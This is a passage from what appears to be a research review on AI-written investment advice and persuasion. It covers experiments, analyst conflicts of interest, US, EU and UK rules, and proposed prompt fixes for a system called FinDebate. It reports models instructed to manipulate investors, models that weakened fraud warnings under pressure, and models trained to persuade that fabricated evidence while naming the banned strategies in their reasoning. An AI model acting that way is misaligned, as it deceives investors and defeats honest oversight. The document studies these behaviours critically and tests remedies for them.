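| Asked to consult a professional adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

The first row covers people who already favoured the promoted fund or were undecided. In that row, "much more" means at least half of what they had placed in the other fund. The second row covers people who had favoured the other fund. Both versions of Gemini had significantly larger effects than the cards on the first three outcomes, but they differed significantly from each other only on the first.

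The condition that gave the model a goal but banned deception is the closer match for FinDebate, whose Leader prompt also sets a goal, demands accuracy and doesn't call for appeals to fear or guilt. In this experiment, the model with the ban won over almost as many people as the model told to manipulate them, so banning deception may not make such a goal harmless.

It's less clear how well Gemini followed the ban, because the researchers counted manipulative cues only in separate conversations about public policy. In those, 8.8% of the goal-only model's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 30.3% when the researchers had asked for cues.

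Participants in the finance experiment also rated Gemini on a five-point scale. They tended to agree that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective (an average of 3.56 for the goal-only version and 3.47 for the manipulative one). They agreed more strongly that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves (3.80 and 3.82). These are high scores for a model that was arguing for one side, and the instruction to manipulate hardly changed them, though no one rated a neutral adviser for comparison.

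The experiment measured influence but can't show whether that influence did any harm. If good and bad years were equally likely, the stable fund would gain 3% a year on average and the risky one nothing. But the researchers didn't tell participants how likely each was, so neither fund was the right answer. The published figures also combine people Gemini steered towards the stable fund with people it steered towards the risky one.

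Indian participants differed significantly from both British and American participants in how often they strengthened their preference, staked the bonus or asked for a professional adviser. British and American participants differed significantly from each other only in how often they staked the bonus. Because these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, and the Indian participants chose between different funds, they don't show whether Gemini was more persuasive in one country than in another.

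### Following advice part of the way

People were more independent in an experiment on pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

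The models recommended an allocation from the same table of products that the participants saw. GPT-4 Turbo's most common answer, given in 32 of 100 attempts, put 20% in the two safest products and 30% in one of the two riskiest. GPT-4o's most common answer, given in 16 of 100, put 40% in the two safest. A person who asked either model once would therefore usually have received a portfolio other than its most common one.

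After seeing one of the two recommendations, 81% of participants changed their allocation, moving about halfway towards the recommendation on average. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. That is a large influence for advice that consisted of a column of percentages, but participants still gave more weight to their own first choice.

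Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. With the paragraph, 41% of the difference carried over, compared with 32% without it. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the data are consistent with the paragraph having any effect from a slight reduction to an increase of about 20 percentage points. This is some evidence that the recommendation matters more than the text around it, which would limit what an instruction to persuade could add. But the paragraph was only a brief explanation of the portfolio, not a full report written to be as convincing as possible.

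Participants' resistance to the advice didn't closely reflect its quality. After making their choice, 27% said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. People who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

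People whose original portfolio offered less return for its risk than the recommended one had the most to gain from the advice. They changed their portfolios more than others did, but they didn't end up significantly closer to the recommendation. Moving halfway toward a recommendation reduces the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice by about the same amount, and investors can do it without being able to tell the two apart.

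### Persuasion when the right answer is known

An instruction to persuade can also help people. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) told GPT-4o to correct false beliefs about investing, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts the market, and put finance professors' reasoning into the prompt. Each participant rated their agreement with ten misconceptions from −100 to 100, then discussed the one they held most strongly.

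In the main comparison, participants who talked to the persuading model lowered their agreement with a misconception by 49 points more than people who did an unrelated task. A second group talked to a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told only to discuss the misconception. These conversations had no measurable effect on average, but 27.6% of the group became at least five points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

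The model's uncertainty may explain some of this. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with the misconceptions, its answers to several of them ranged from agreement to disagreement. A model given no goal might therefore have endorsed the belief it was meant to discuss. This is a good reason not to assume that a neutral prompt is always safer than a persuasive one.

The 49-point figure is probably too high. The researchers dropped participants whose conversations strayed from the topic, but only from the group with the persuading model. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of each of the others. They also measured stated beliefs, and people may report a new belief without changing how they invest. In a separate study, though, the change in stated beliefs was still present after ten days.

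Ross and colleagues knew the right answer before they wrote the prompt, which is the larger difference from an investment report. They also never told the model to argue for a misconception, so their results don't show that the model persuaded people because it was right.

Participants who knew less about finance found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. This helped them here because the chatbot was correct, but the same trust would make them more vulnerable to a bad recommendation.

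In a third study, the researchers varied how sophisticated the explanations were. Participants who received explanations pitched below their level moved about 29 points less than those who received matching ones, and rated the AI less competent. The model argued for the truth in every version, so these participants discounted good advice because it sounded too simple.

### Fraud warnings under pressure

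Unlike the experiments above, in which the AI influenced the investor, Powdthavee used scripted investors who tried to talk a model out of its warnings. Seven models gave advice on 12 investments, six of which were fraudulent or had implausible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. The models had no system prompt, so their only objective was to answer the investor. After the first reply, the investor pushed back, for example by expressing enthusiasm or mentioning other people who had invested.

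None of the models initially endorsed any of the six bad investments, and they reversed their position in only 9 of 3,350 later replies. When 1,201 US adults played the adviser in the same scenarios, 13–14% endorsed the bad investments before any pressure. Most of these people scored well on a financial literacy test. Financially literate adults who miss such obvious warning signs are unlikely to notice a subtle imbalance in a report on a real company.

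The models' advantage partly reflects general caution. They endorsed ordinary investments, such as an index fund, 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. But they still distinguished between the investments, since they almost never warned about the ordinary ones.

The models also differed in how they responded to pushback from the investor. After the first round, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. When the signs of trouble were less obvious, Gemini gave weaker warnings than the other models even before the investor pushed back.

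In a further test, closer to a commercial setting, Powdthavee added a system prompt designed to maximise user satisfaction. Warnings weakened by 0.44 points, but every reply still contained one. This suggests that a model's training can withstand some pressure from its instructions, at least when the danger is obvious.

Neither this study nor those on pensions and misconceptions told a model to persuade readers of a fixed recommendation. The satisfaction prompt let the model advise against the investment, which FinDebate's Leader can't do. Mixed quarterly results also give a model no clear sign of fraud to react to. The three studies are good evidence that AI advice can be useful and that people don't follow it blindly, but they offer little direct evidence about reports written to defend a recommendation.

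### When the reader is another model

Models recognise bad schemes better than many people do, so an investor might ask one to judge the recommendation in a persuasive report. That would help only if the report did not persuade the model too.

In Huang and colleagues' trading experiment, people and models working together did better than either alone when they read the analytical commentary published after the market closed. This gives some support for using a model as a second reader, though only three people took part.

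In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models reading an analyst's report form their own view or copy the analyst's. They collected 8,868 analyst reports, each with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating in its first sentence. They told 18 models to analyse the reports logically and give their own ratings. The models saw each report in three versions: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a fake rating in that sentence.

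The sentence clearly affected the models' ratings, although the reports averaged about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 94.6% of the time when it could see the analyst's rating and 87.4% when it couldn't. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 90.6% and 79.5%. Copying a real rating can be sensible, because the analyst may know things that the report leaves out. A fake rating adds no such information and conflicts with the rest of the report, but Hu and Zhao found that even GPT-5 and GPT-4 sometimes followed it.

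The high agreement without the first sentence is harder to interpret. The analysts were bullish in 72% of the 8,868 reports and bearish in 26, so a model that always answered "bullish" would have matched them 72% of the time. The rest of each report also contains arguments for its rating, which remain after the rating is deleted.

Agreeing with the analysts didn't make the models accurate. When the models could see the analysts' ratings, their own ratings matched later returns about 33% of the time, roughly the same as the analysts'. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, because Hu and Zhao had classed 40% of the outcomes as neutral and 30% each as bullish and bearish. Hiding the analysts' ratings made some models more accurate and others less.

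Hu and Zhao also tried removing sentences with strongly opinionated words before the models read the reports. This improved the models' performance by two to four points, especially for small models such as Qwen3-8B. Such a filter could delete a claim that ABM had "a strong quarter", but it couldn't restore the loss of $0.20 a share the writer had left out.

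## Conflicts of interest among human analysts and the rules on fair presentation

A firm that publishes investment reports can profit when readers act on them, even if the advice is bad. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in human analysts for decades, and regulators have written rules to limit it. There is much less evidence on AI-written reports.

### Who gains when readers follow a call

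A broker that charges commission earns it on losing trades as well as winning ones. If a broker earns $2 a trade and more persuasive wording in a report raises the number of trades from 500 to 800, the broker earns another $600. Buy recommendations usually bring in more business than sell recommendations, because any customer can buy a share but few will sell one they don't already own.

Investment banks have a further motive to cover companies favourably. They earn underwriting fees for selling a company's new shares or bonds to investors, and the managers who choose the bank like favourable coverage. Managers have also complained to analysts about low ratings and cut off contact with those who didn't give positive ones.

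Researchers disagree about which motive matters more. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) cites one study that attributed analysts' optimism to the need to generate trades, and others that found an effect of underwriting. It also cites a study that found that analysts respond to the pressure to please potential clients, but that their favourable recommendations don't win the underwriting work.

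A paid promoter has the least reason to care about accuracy, because later changes in the share price affect only the readers. The promoter may take a fee from the company, or buy its shares, praise them and sell as soon as readers have pushed up the price.

Companies that sell report-writing software depend on subscriptions, so they need satisfied users, who can judge a report's style long before its accuracy.

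For AI-written advice, researchers have documented only the last of these pressures, and only in experiments. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, for example, tested a cheerful AI adviser and a careful one. A company that used ratings to choose between them would sell the cheerful one, although its advice was no better. No published study seems to show a broker, bank or promoter using a persuasion instruction to raise its own income. Their motives would be the same as with human analysts, but it isn't known how often they act on them.

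### Optimistic ratings beside cautious forecasts

Analysts may recommend too many shares because they gain financially from it, or because they are sincerely too optimistic about the companies they have chosen to follow. Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished between these explanations by comparing the same analyst's recommendations and earnings forecasts.

An analyst who is honestly optimistic about a company should be optimistic in both the recommendation and the earnings forecast. An analyst who wants to please managers has reason to combine a high recommendation with a low forecast, because managers like to beat forecasts. Earnings of $1.03 a share are good news if analysts forecast $1.00, but a disappointment if they forecast $1.05.

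The researchers used 112,694 recommendations and 460,936 annual earnings forecasts for US companies from 1994 to 2002. They called an analyst "affiliated" with a company if the analyst's firm had recently underwritten the company's shares. Among companies that had recently issued shares, affiliated analysts gave an average rating of 4.02 on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), compared with 3.87 for other analysts. Yet the affiliated analysts' average earnings forecast was lower, at $1.37 a share compared with $1.44.

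These averages could differ because the two groups covered different companies. The researchers checked whether an analyst who was unusually positive in a recommendation was also unusually positive in a forecast for the same company. They found no clear relationship among unaffiliated analysts, but affiliated analysts' more optimistic recommendations went with more pessimistic forecasts. That pattern is hard to explain as honest optimism.

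That result is based on only 440 forecasts by affiliated analysts, and the difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.058). However, the timing of updates supports it. Affiliated analysts waited about 81 days longer than others before lowering a strong buy recommendation, but they updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed. They evidently had new information and were slow to use it only in their recommendations.

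Malmendier and Shanthikumar also tried to measure how common this behaviour was. In their simpler measure, they counted a case as strategic distortion whenever the recommendation was more optimistic than the forecast, which gave 76%. Random variation alone would put about half of cases in that group. For a stricter measure, they worked out the recommendation implied by each analyst's own forecasts. This gave 52%, with 29% erring in the opposite direction.

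### How small and large investors reacted

In an earlier working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) examined how investors traded after recommendations. They couldn't see who was trading, so they attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and trades over $50,000 to institutions, and left out the rest.

For each trade, they inferred whether the buyer or the seller had demanded immediate execution. They then calculated

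trade imbalance = (buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells).

If buyers start 60 trades and sellers start 40, the imbalance is 0.2. The researchers compared the imbalance with the norm for the same share and type of investor that year. The table shows reactions on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day, for analysts with no underwriting tie to the company.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
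|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if each recommendation were one level lower than stated, while small traders took it literally. The large traders had good reason, since fewer than 5% of the 121,130 recommendations were to sell. Large traders discounted buy and strong buy recommendations further when the analyst was affiliated, but small traders did not.

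Small investors took analysts' ratings at face value, even though almost none were negative. They may not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, but that wouldn't explain why they trusted the ratings of analysts in general. They also showed no special response to firms that never did underwriting, which are fairly easy to identify.

Over a year, buying and selling as unaffiliated analysts recommended trailed the market by 4.5%, while following affiliated analysts trailed it by 17.8%. Most of the difference between the two groups may come from the kind of company that banks bring to market. Among companies that had recently issued shares, following unaffiliated analysts returned 13.8% and following affiliated analysts returned 11.5%, while buying shares in all of them returned 15.8%.

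Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) similarly found that small traders were net buyers after analysts revised a recommendation, whatever the new recommendation was, and lost money on average. Large traders tended to sell after downgrades and made money.

Both studies use old data, and in the early 2000s trade size became a poor guide to who was trading. They are still strong evidence that many individual investors didn't allow for an adviser's incentives, even when the overall pattern of advice was easy to see. Competition between analysts didn't solve the problem either, since Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts inflated their recommendations more when more analysts covered the share.

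### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bank that wants favourable research has to influence its analysts one at a time, and some will resist, whereas a software developer can put one persuasion instruction into a prompt and apply it to every report.

Human analysts mostly err towards optimism, and large investors could correct for that by lowering every rating a level. But FinDebate's instruction tells the model to argue as persuasively for a Short call as for a Long one, and the same correction would exaggerate an overstated Short call further.

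Human analysts' ratings also remained useful as a ranking. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested a strategy of buying only the strong buys and selling everything else, which trailed the market by 2.5% with unaffiliated analysts and 3.9% with affiliated ones. Investors couldn't use FinDebate's conviction levels to pick out the strongest calls in this way, because nearly all of the levels are about 75%.

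An instruction in a prompt is much easier to identify than a human motive. Malmendier and Shanthikumar had to infer analysts' motives from hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and the US authorities who took action against large banks in 2003 relied heavily on internal emails. Anyone can read FinDebate's instruction, because Cai and colleagues published it. A broker's compliance staff could read their own firm's prompts, or compare reports generated with and without an instruction to persuade.

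This advantage depends on access to the prompt, which firms don't have to publish and customers reading a report won't normally see. A prompt also doesn't reveal a model's existing leanings, such as those Lee and colleagues found.

### United States rules on research and promotion

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The general standards in FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* require brokers' communications to be fair and balanced and to give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Brokers may not make exaggerated, unwarranted or misleading claims, or leave out a material fact if the omission would make the rest misleading.

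The rule requires firms to present risks and benefits in a balanced way, with explanations suited to the audience. If a communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before the firm uses it.

A separate FINRA rule for research reports, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, took effect in 2015. Firms must have policies reasonably designed to promote objective research that reflects their analysts' "truly held opinions". They must shield analysts from pressure by investment bankers and sales staff, and may not promise a company a favourable rating in return for business.

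The report itself must also meet several requirements:

- Its facts must come from reliable information.
- Its recommendation must have a reasonable basis, with a fair presentation of the risks that might prevent it from succeeding.
- It must define each rating and its time horizon, in line with the rating's plain meaning.
- It must give the percentages of all the firm's rated shares that are buys, holds and sells.
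- It must disclose material conflicts, such as an analyst's own holding in the company or recent underwriting work by the firm.

The percentages would help to expose a model that almost always recommended buying. They wouldn't expose one that argued too strongly on both sides.

FINRA also regulates how firms pay their analysts. A committee that reviews lead analysts' pay must consider ratings from clients and sales staff, but also how well the analysts' recommendations matched the later performance of the shares. Software companies have no such obligation when they decide which version of a model to sell.

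The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, in force since 2003, requires each research report from a broker to include the analyst's statement that the report accurately reflects their personal views. The analyst must also state whether any of their pay depends on the specific recommendations or views in the report.

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who publicises a share in return for payment from the company, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. This applies whether a person or a model writes the text. It doesn't cover a promoter who owns the shares but takes no payment, although general fraud law may.

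FINRA's rules apply only to its member firms. A website that sells the same AI-written reports to every subscriber might not count as a broker. Under *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, genuine publishers of impersonal investment advice don't have to register as investment advisers either. Fraud law still applies to them, but the detailed rules on balance and analysts' independence mostly don't.

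### European Union and United Kingdom rules

Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies more broadly. It covers people who produce or distribute investment recommendations for the public, including some who don't work for a financial firm. They must take reasonable care to present the information objectively and must disclose their interests and conflicts.

A supplementary regulation from 2016 requires writers to clearly separate facts from opinions and estimates, indicate any doubt about a source's reliability, label forecasts and state the main assumptions behind them. Investment firms and other professional producers must also explain what a recommendation means, give its time horizon and include appropriate risk warnings.

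EU law has also tightened the rules on research that companies pay for. Under changes that member states had to apply from June 2026, investment firms may distribute a report as "issuer-sponsored research" only if its producer followed an EU code of conduct.

In the UK, the FCA requires authorised firms' communications to be "fair, clear and not misleading". When a firm tells retail clients about the benefits of an investment, it must also give a fair and prominent indication of the risks. It may not disguise or play down important warnings. The UK has also kept its own version of Article 20.

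Unauthorised businesses in the UK generally may not invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm approves the message. FCA guidance treats a message as an inducement if, on its face, it seeks to persuade people to invest. Telling a model to maximise persuasion makes the text more promotional, so the report is more likely to count as a financial promotion.

These duties apply to people and firms, so the same text can be subject to strict rules when a broker sends it but very few rules when a general-purpose chatbot produces it on request. Many of the young investors in the FCA's poll didn't know this.

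### Regulators on generative AI

Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), FINRA restates that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them. Firms may use generative AI if they vet, test and monitor it, and FINRA suggests controls for problems such as invented facts.

In the same notice, FINRA proposes to relax the rules on how firms supervise their messages to retail investors. It argues that approving every message in advance is difficult when AI can produce so many so quickly. Each firm would decide which kinds of message need approval before use, considering factors such as whether the message recommends an investment and whether the firm has tailored it to a particular reader. The standards for content would stay the same.

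FINRA also proposes to delete the specific requirements for recommendations in Rule 2210, such as disclosing a financial interest in the share, and rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced. This would matter most for short promotional messages. Full research reports would still have to comply with Rule 2241.

None of these changes is in force. In its policy agenda of 12 October 2026, FINRA planned to send the proposal to the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. It was still drafting guidance on AI tools after meeting with interested parties in September. It was also considering how to simplify the research rules.

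In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use to influence investors. The proposal would probably have applied directly to a broker whose software was designed to increase trading. The SEC has also ended the commitments that 12 firms made in the settlement of the earlier research scandals. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* gives the adoption of Rule 2241 as one of the reasons.

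The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said in 2024 that the managers of investment firms remain responsible for decisions made with AI. In 2025 it warned retail investors that public AI tools can be wrong and that no financial regulator supervises them. The UK's FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan to introduce rules specific to AI.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision, if this is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion. The ban probably doesn't cover an ordinary one-sided report, but it might cover one that used invented evidence to sell a worthless share.

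### Applying the rules to a persuasion instruction

A US broker couldn't defend a misleading report by saying that a model wrote it. The illustrative Short opening about ABM, which leaves out the lawsuit behind the company's loss, would very likely break Rule 2210 because the omission makes the true figures misleading. The Long opening, which gives only adjusted earnings, would be riskier in a message to beginners than in one to professionals, because brokers must consider their audience.

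The duty to present risks fairly also limits what FinDebate's last stage could do at a broker. If the Leader agent shortened an important warning to make the report more convincing, the firm could breach that duty even if every remaining sentence was true. The same edit would conflict with the UK rule against playing down warnings, and probably with the EU duty of objective presentation.

No regulator appears to have decided whether the instruction breaks any of these rules. Rule 2210 applies to the text that customers receive, so a balanced report wouldn't seem to violate it merely because the prompt asked for persuasion. Rule 2241 also covers a firm's policies and procedures, and a regulator could treat a prompt as one of these. A standing instruction to make every call as persuasive as possible would then seem to conflict with the duty to promote objective research. In the EU, the same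 instruction would make it harder for a firm to show that it had taken reasonable care.

It's also unclear whose "truly held opinions" an AI-written report contains. Under Rule 2241, a research analyst is a person associated with the firm. If a human analyst decides on a Long call and uses a model only to draft the text, a preservation constraint helps protect that analyst's opinion. If the model chooses the call, an analyst would have to examine the evidence and agree with the call before honestly certifying the report as their own view. The rules don't specify how much checking this requires.

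Conviction levels also raise a problem under Rule 2210, which bans predictions of an investment's performance, with exceptions for mathematical illustrations, some analysis tools and price targets in research reports. According to an SEC notice (2026), the exception for illustrations doesn't cover a calculator that predicts how likely an outcome is. A conviction level that gives a share a 75% chance of rising looks similar to that kind of prediction.

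On the other hand, regulators allow buy ratings, and every buy rating implies a prediction. If a regulator treated the conviction level as part of the rating, the report would have to define it in line with its plain meaning. FinDebate's prompts don't define it. Either way, a broker would struggle to justify a 75% conviction level that came from a template, because the rule also bans unwarranted forecasts.

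FINRA (2026) has proposed allowing projected performance and target returns if they have a sound basis. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Revisits Proposal to Align Rule 2210 with the SEC Marketing Rule*, firms still couldn't include them in messages to a mass retail audience. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects to relaxing the ban because investors often rely heavily on very uncertain projections. The proposal was still awaiting the SEC's decision in mid-October.

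Personalised reports may expose the largest gap in these rules. Rule 2241 excludes communications that go to fewer than 15 people, and the specific disclosures for recommendations in Rule 2210 apply only to communications that reach more than 25 retail investors. These limits made sense when an analyst took days to write a report. A model given one persuasion instruction could write a different report on the same company for each of 10,000 customers. The firm would still have to be fair and balanced, and would have to act in each retail customer's best interest when recommending a share. But if FINRA counted each version as a separate communication, the firm might not have to make many of the disclosures required in a single shared report.

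## Instructions and tests that would protect accuracy

Regulators set standards for the finished report and leave firms to decide how to meet them. For a system like FinDebate, meeting those standards would mean changing the Leader's instruction and several steps around it. No published study seems to have tested these changes together on investment reports, and each has a drawback.

### Letting the critic withdraw a call

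FinDebate's Skeptic can find a fatal flaw in a recommendation but can't change the recommendation. Cai and colleagues locked the recommendations partly because debating agents often fail to keep a consistent stance across a long report. A critic that could change recommendations would bring back some of that inconsistency, and it would sometimes be wrong.

Withdrawing a call is safer than reversing it. Suppose 58 of 100 calls are right and the critic objects to 20 of the 100. If 12 of the 20 are wrong, reversing them all raises accuracy to 62%, and withdrawing them leaves 80 calls, of which 62.5% are right. If only eight are wrong, which is about what random objections would produce, reversing them all lowers accuracy to 54%, while withdrawing them leaves it at 57.5%.

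A sensible rule would let the critic withdraw a call immediately but require it to send the call back to the five analysts before reversing it. The critic would also have to cite the transcript passage that supports its objection, so that a quirk of wording in the draft couldn't change the advice.

Criticising drafts doesn't necessarily make reports harder to read. In the contest that Takayanagi and colleagues ran, the system that staged a debate between a Bull and a Bear before choosing a side had the second-lowest readability rating, 4.72 out of 7. But Jetsons, which also used agents to criticise its drafts, tied for the highest at 5.81. The two systems differ in many other ways, so these ratings are weak evidence about how criticism affects readability.

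### Allowing Neutral

FinDebate's synthesiser can already choose Neutral, but the later prompts mention only Long and Short calls and don't let any agent change a weak call to Neutral.

The report should also define the term, which could mean either "We expect the price to stay within 2% of today's" or "We can't tell which way the price will move." Only the first is a forecast that readers can check. The second may apply to a share that is about to move a lot, and labelling it "No call" would avoid the confusion.

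Neutral calls give readers less to act on, and a system could protect its record by calling every difficult case Neutral. Publishing the percentage of companies that received a Long or Short call would make this visible.

### Taking conviction from the record

Instead of writing 75% into a template, a developer could calculate conviction from how often similar calls came true. A small record needs some caution, which a simple formula can supply:

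conviction = (right calls + 10) ÷ (all calls + 20).

This has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary calls, half of them right. A system with six right calls out of eight would state 57%, while one with 225 out of 300 would state 73%, although both have been right 75% of the time. The choice of 20 is a judgement, and a more cautious developer could use a larger number.

The record should cover only events after the model's training data ended. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model cited COVID-19 as a risk when it read earnings calls from 2019. Telling it to ignore later events didn't help. Removing company names isn't reliable either, because in another study models worked out hidden names and dates from small clues.

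Developers would then need to check that the new figures beat a simple alternative. Ghosh and Devarakonda use a skill score for this:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

If a system is right 58% of the time, stating 75% confidence gives it a skill score of −0.09 against a coin flip, while stating 58% gives it +0.03. Ghosh and Devarakonda also compare forecasts with the share of recent returns that were positive, which accounts for a rising market.

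The main drawback is time, because estimating a hit rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 independent calls. Separate estimates for each horizon or strength of evidence take more. The record may also stop applying when a provider updates the model. Readers will probably find a report that gives a figure of 57% less exciting than one that gives 75%.

### Showing the strongest contrary evidence

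A separate agent could search the transcript for the best evidence against the recommendation, without seeing the draft's arguments for it. The final report would put that evidence in its first paragraph. A Long report on ABM would have to open with the GAAP loss and the lawsuit as well as the adjusted profit.

Putting the strongest contrary evidence in the opening makes the opening longer and probably less persuasive. It can also create false balance. After an excellent quarter, that evidence may be trivial, and placing it prominently would exaggerate its importance. The agent should therefore be allowed to report that it found nothing serious.

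### Checking claims after the last rewrite

The fact check needs to come last, because a check before the Leader's rewrite can't catch errors that the Leader adds. The checker needs the transcript and a neutral prompt. It would split the report into single claims, search the transcript for a passage that supports each one, and label the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. The system would correct or delete contradicted claims, mark reasonable inferences as opinion, and check any new wording.

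Chatwal and colleagues, who came second for correct decisions, included a self-reflection step intended to reduce invented facts. The contest can't show how much that step contributed.

This kind of check requires extra model calls and can make the prose choppier. A check that is too strict would also remove interpretation, because an analyst's useful conclusions often don't appear in the transcript.

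### A revised final instruction

The following text is an illustration, not a tested prompt. It assumes that the claim check runs afterwards as a separate step.

> *Illustration, revised final step:* Write the final report from the draft, the Skeptic's notes and the full transcript. Keep each call only if the evidence supports it. Otherwise, withdraw it and explain why in one sentence. Copy the conviction level from the track record, and don't word the call more confidently than that. In the first paragraph, give the strongest evidence for and against each call. Take facts only from the transcript, and label your own inferences. Keep a separate section for each horizon. Help readers judge each call for themselves, whether or not they follow it.

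| FinDebate's Leader prompt | Illustrative revision | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the Trust and Skeptic agents' work | Use the draft, the Skeptic's notes and the transcript | The writer can check the source |
| Preserve every Long or Short call | Keep a call only if the evidence supports it | Criticism can change the advice |
| Preserve the conviction levels | Copy them from the track record | The figure reflects past results |
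| Preserve all "persuasive evidence" | Open with the strongest evidence on both sides | Bad news can't disappear into a later section |
| Provide "accurate, actionable guidance" | Use transcript facts and label inferences | Accuracy becomes something a checker can test |
| Keep clear sections for each horizon | Keep them | None |
| Maximise persuasive power and ensure that investors "will be convinced" | Help readers judge the call | The prompt no longer favours whatever wording convinces most |

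The revised instruction could still produce a persuasive report when the evidence is strong. Its results are less stable than the original's, because two runs may differ on whether the evidence supports a recommendation. Repeating that decision several times and withdrawing recommendations that change between runs would help, but it would take more computing and leave fewer recommendations.

The effect of the wording probably depends on the model and the claim. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A model is much less likely to refuse to defend a doubtful share recommendation, because the evidence against it is rarely so clear.

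### Attempts to make persuasion honest

Wei and colleagues tested four remedies in the courtroom game where their models had learned to fabricate evidence. They counted how many of 11 misaligned strategies a model used per game.

The researchers began with detailed guidance, a prompt that defined 31 acceptable strategies and the 11 forbidden ones and told the model not to invent or exaggerate evidence. They also tried adding clean demonstrations by training the models on 614 example games in which a judge model had found no misaligned strategy. The examples came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the change in misaligned strategies per game before the models received any reward for persuading.

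| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The guidance result is the closest evidence of what changing FinDebate's prompts would do, and the improvement was modest. The basic prompt already told the model to be honest, so the figures measure the added benefit of explaining what honesty means. Larger models may follow such guidance better.

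Most of the improvement disappeared once the researchers rewarded the models for changing the juror's belief. The models sometimes identified the prohibited strategies in their written reasoning but used them in their arguments anyway.

Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy used in a game, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief in guilt by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 training steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, they fell by 72.1% and 60.5%.

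The penalties also limited how persuasive the models became. With the basic prompt and no penalty, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by about 76% and 132%. With guidance and penalties, the increases were 27.3% and 26.0%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised them to 31.0% and 48.5%.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. False and distorted evidence, which is the larger concern in an investment report, was harder to reduce. The penalty also counted each strategy only once per game, so after one fabrication a model could add five more without further penalty. A developer adapting this method to reports should penalise every false claim.

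The same model acted as juror, assigned the penalties and measured the results, so the trained models might have learned to exploit its blind spots. This is less worrying because human annotators agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on 30 games, some of them from models trained with the penalty. The trade-offs were also similar with a different model as juror.

#### Why detection alone didn't help

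The fourth remedy was to train the models to recognise fabrications while they learned to persuade. The training examples included real evidence, invented claims, paraphrases of real evidence, and real evidence with one detail changed. This variety prevented a model from identifying fabrications by length alone, since invented claims tended to be shorter.

The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalties reduced misaligned strategies without making the models much better at identifying fabrications.

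This probably happened because the reward for persuasion hadn't changed. A fabrication that convinced the juror still earned the full reward, whether or not the model could identify it when asked. Detection training also did nothing to discourage threats or pressure, which don't depend on false claims.

Fact-checking can still be useful for investment reports if a separate checker can delete false claims or block the report. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, nothing happened to a claim after the model recognised it as false.

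### AnalysisBank

*AnalysisBank* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes some of these changes and doesn't tell the model to maximise persuasion. A model extracted 3,889 patterns of analysis from 550 equity research reports. Under one pattern, if a company's fees fall sharply, but by less than investors expected and by less than a rival's, the model should consider whether the company has gained market share.

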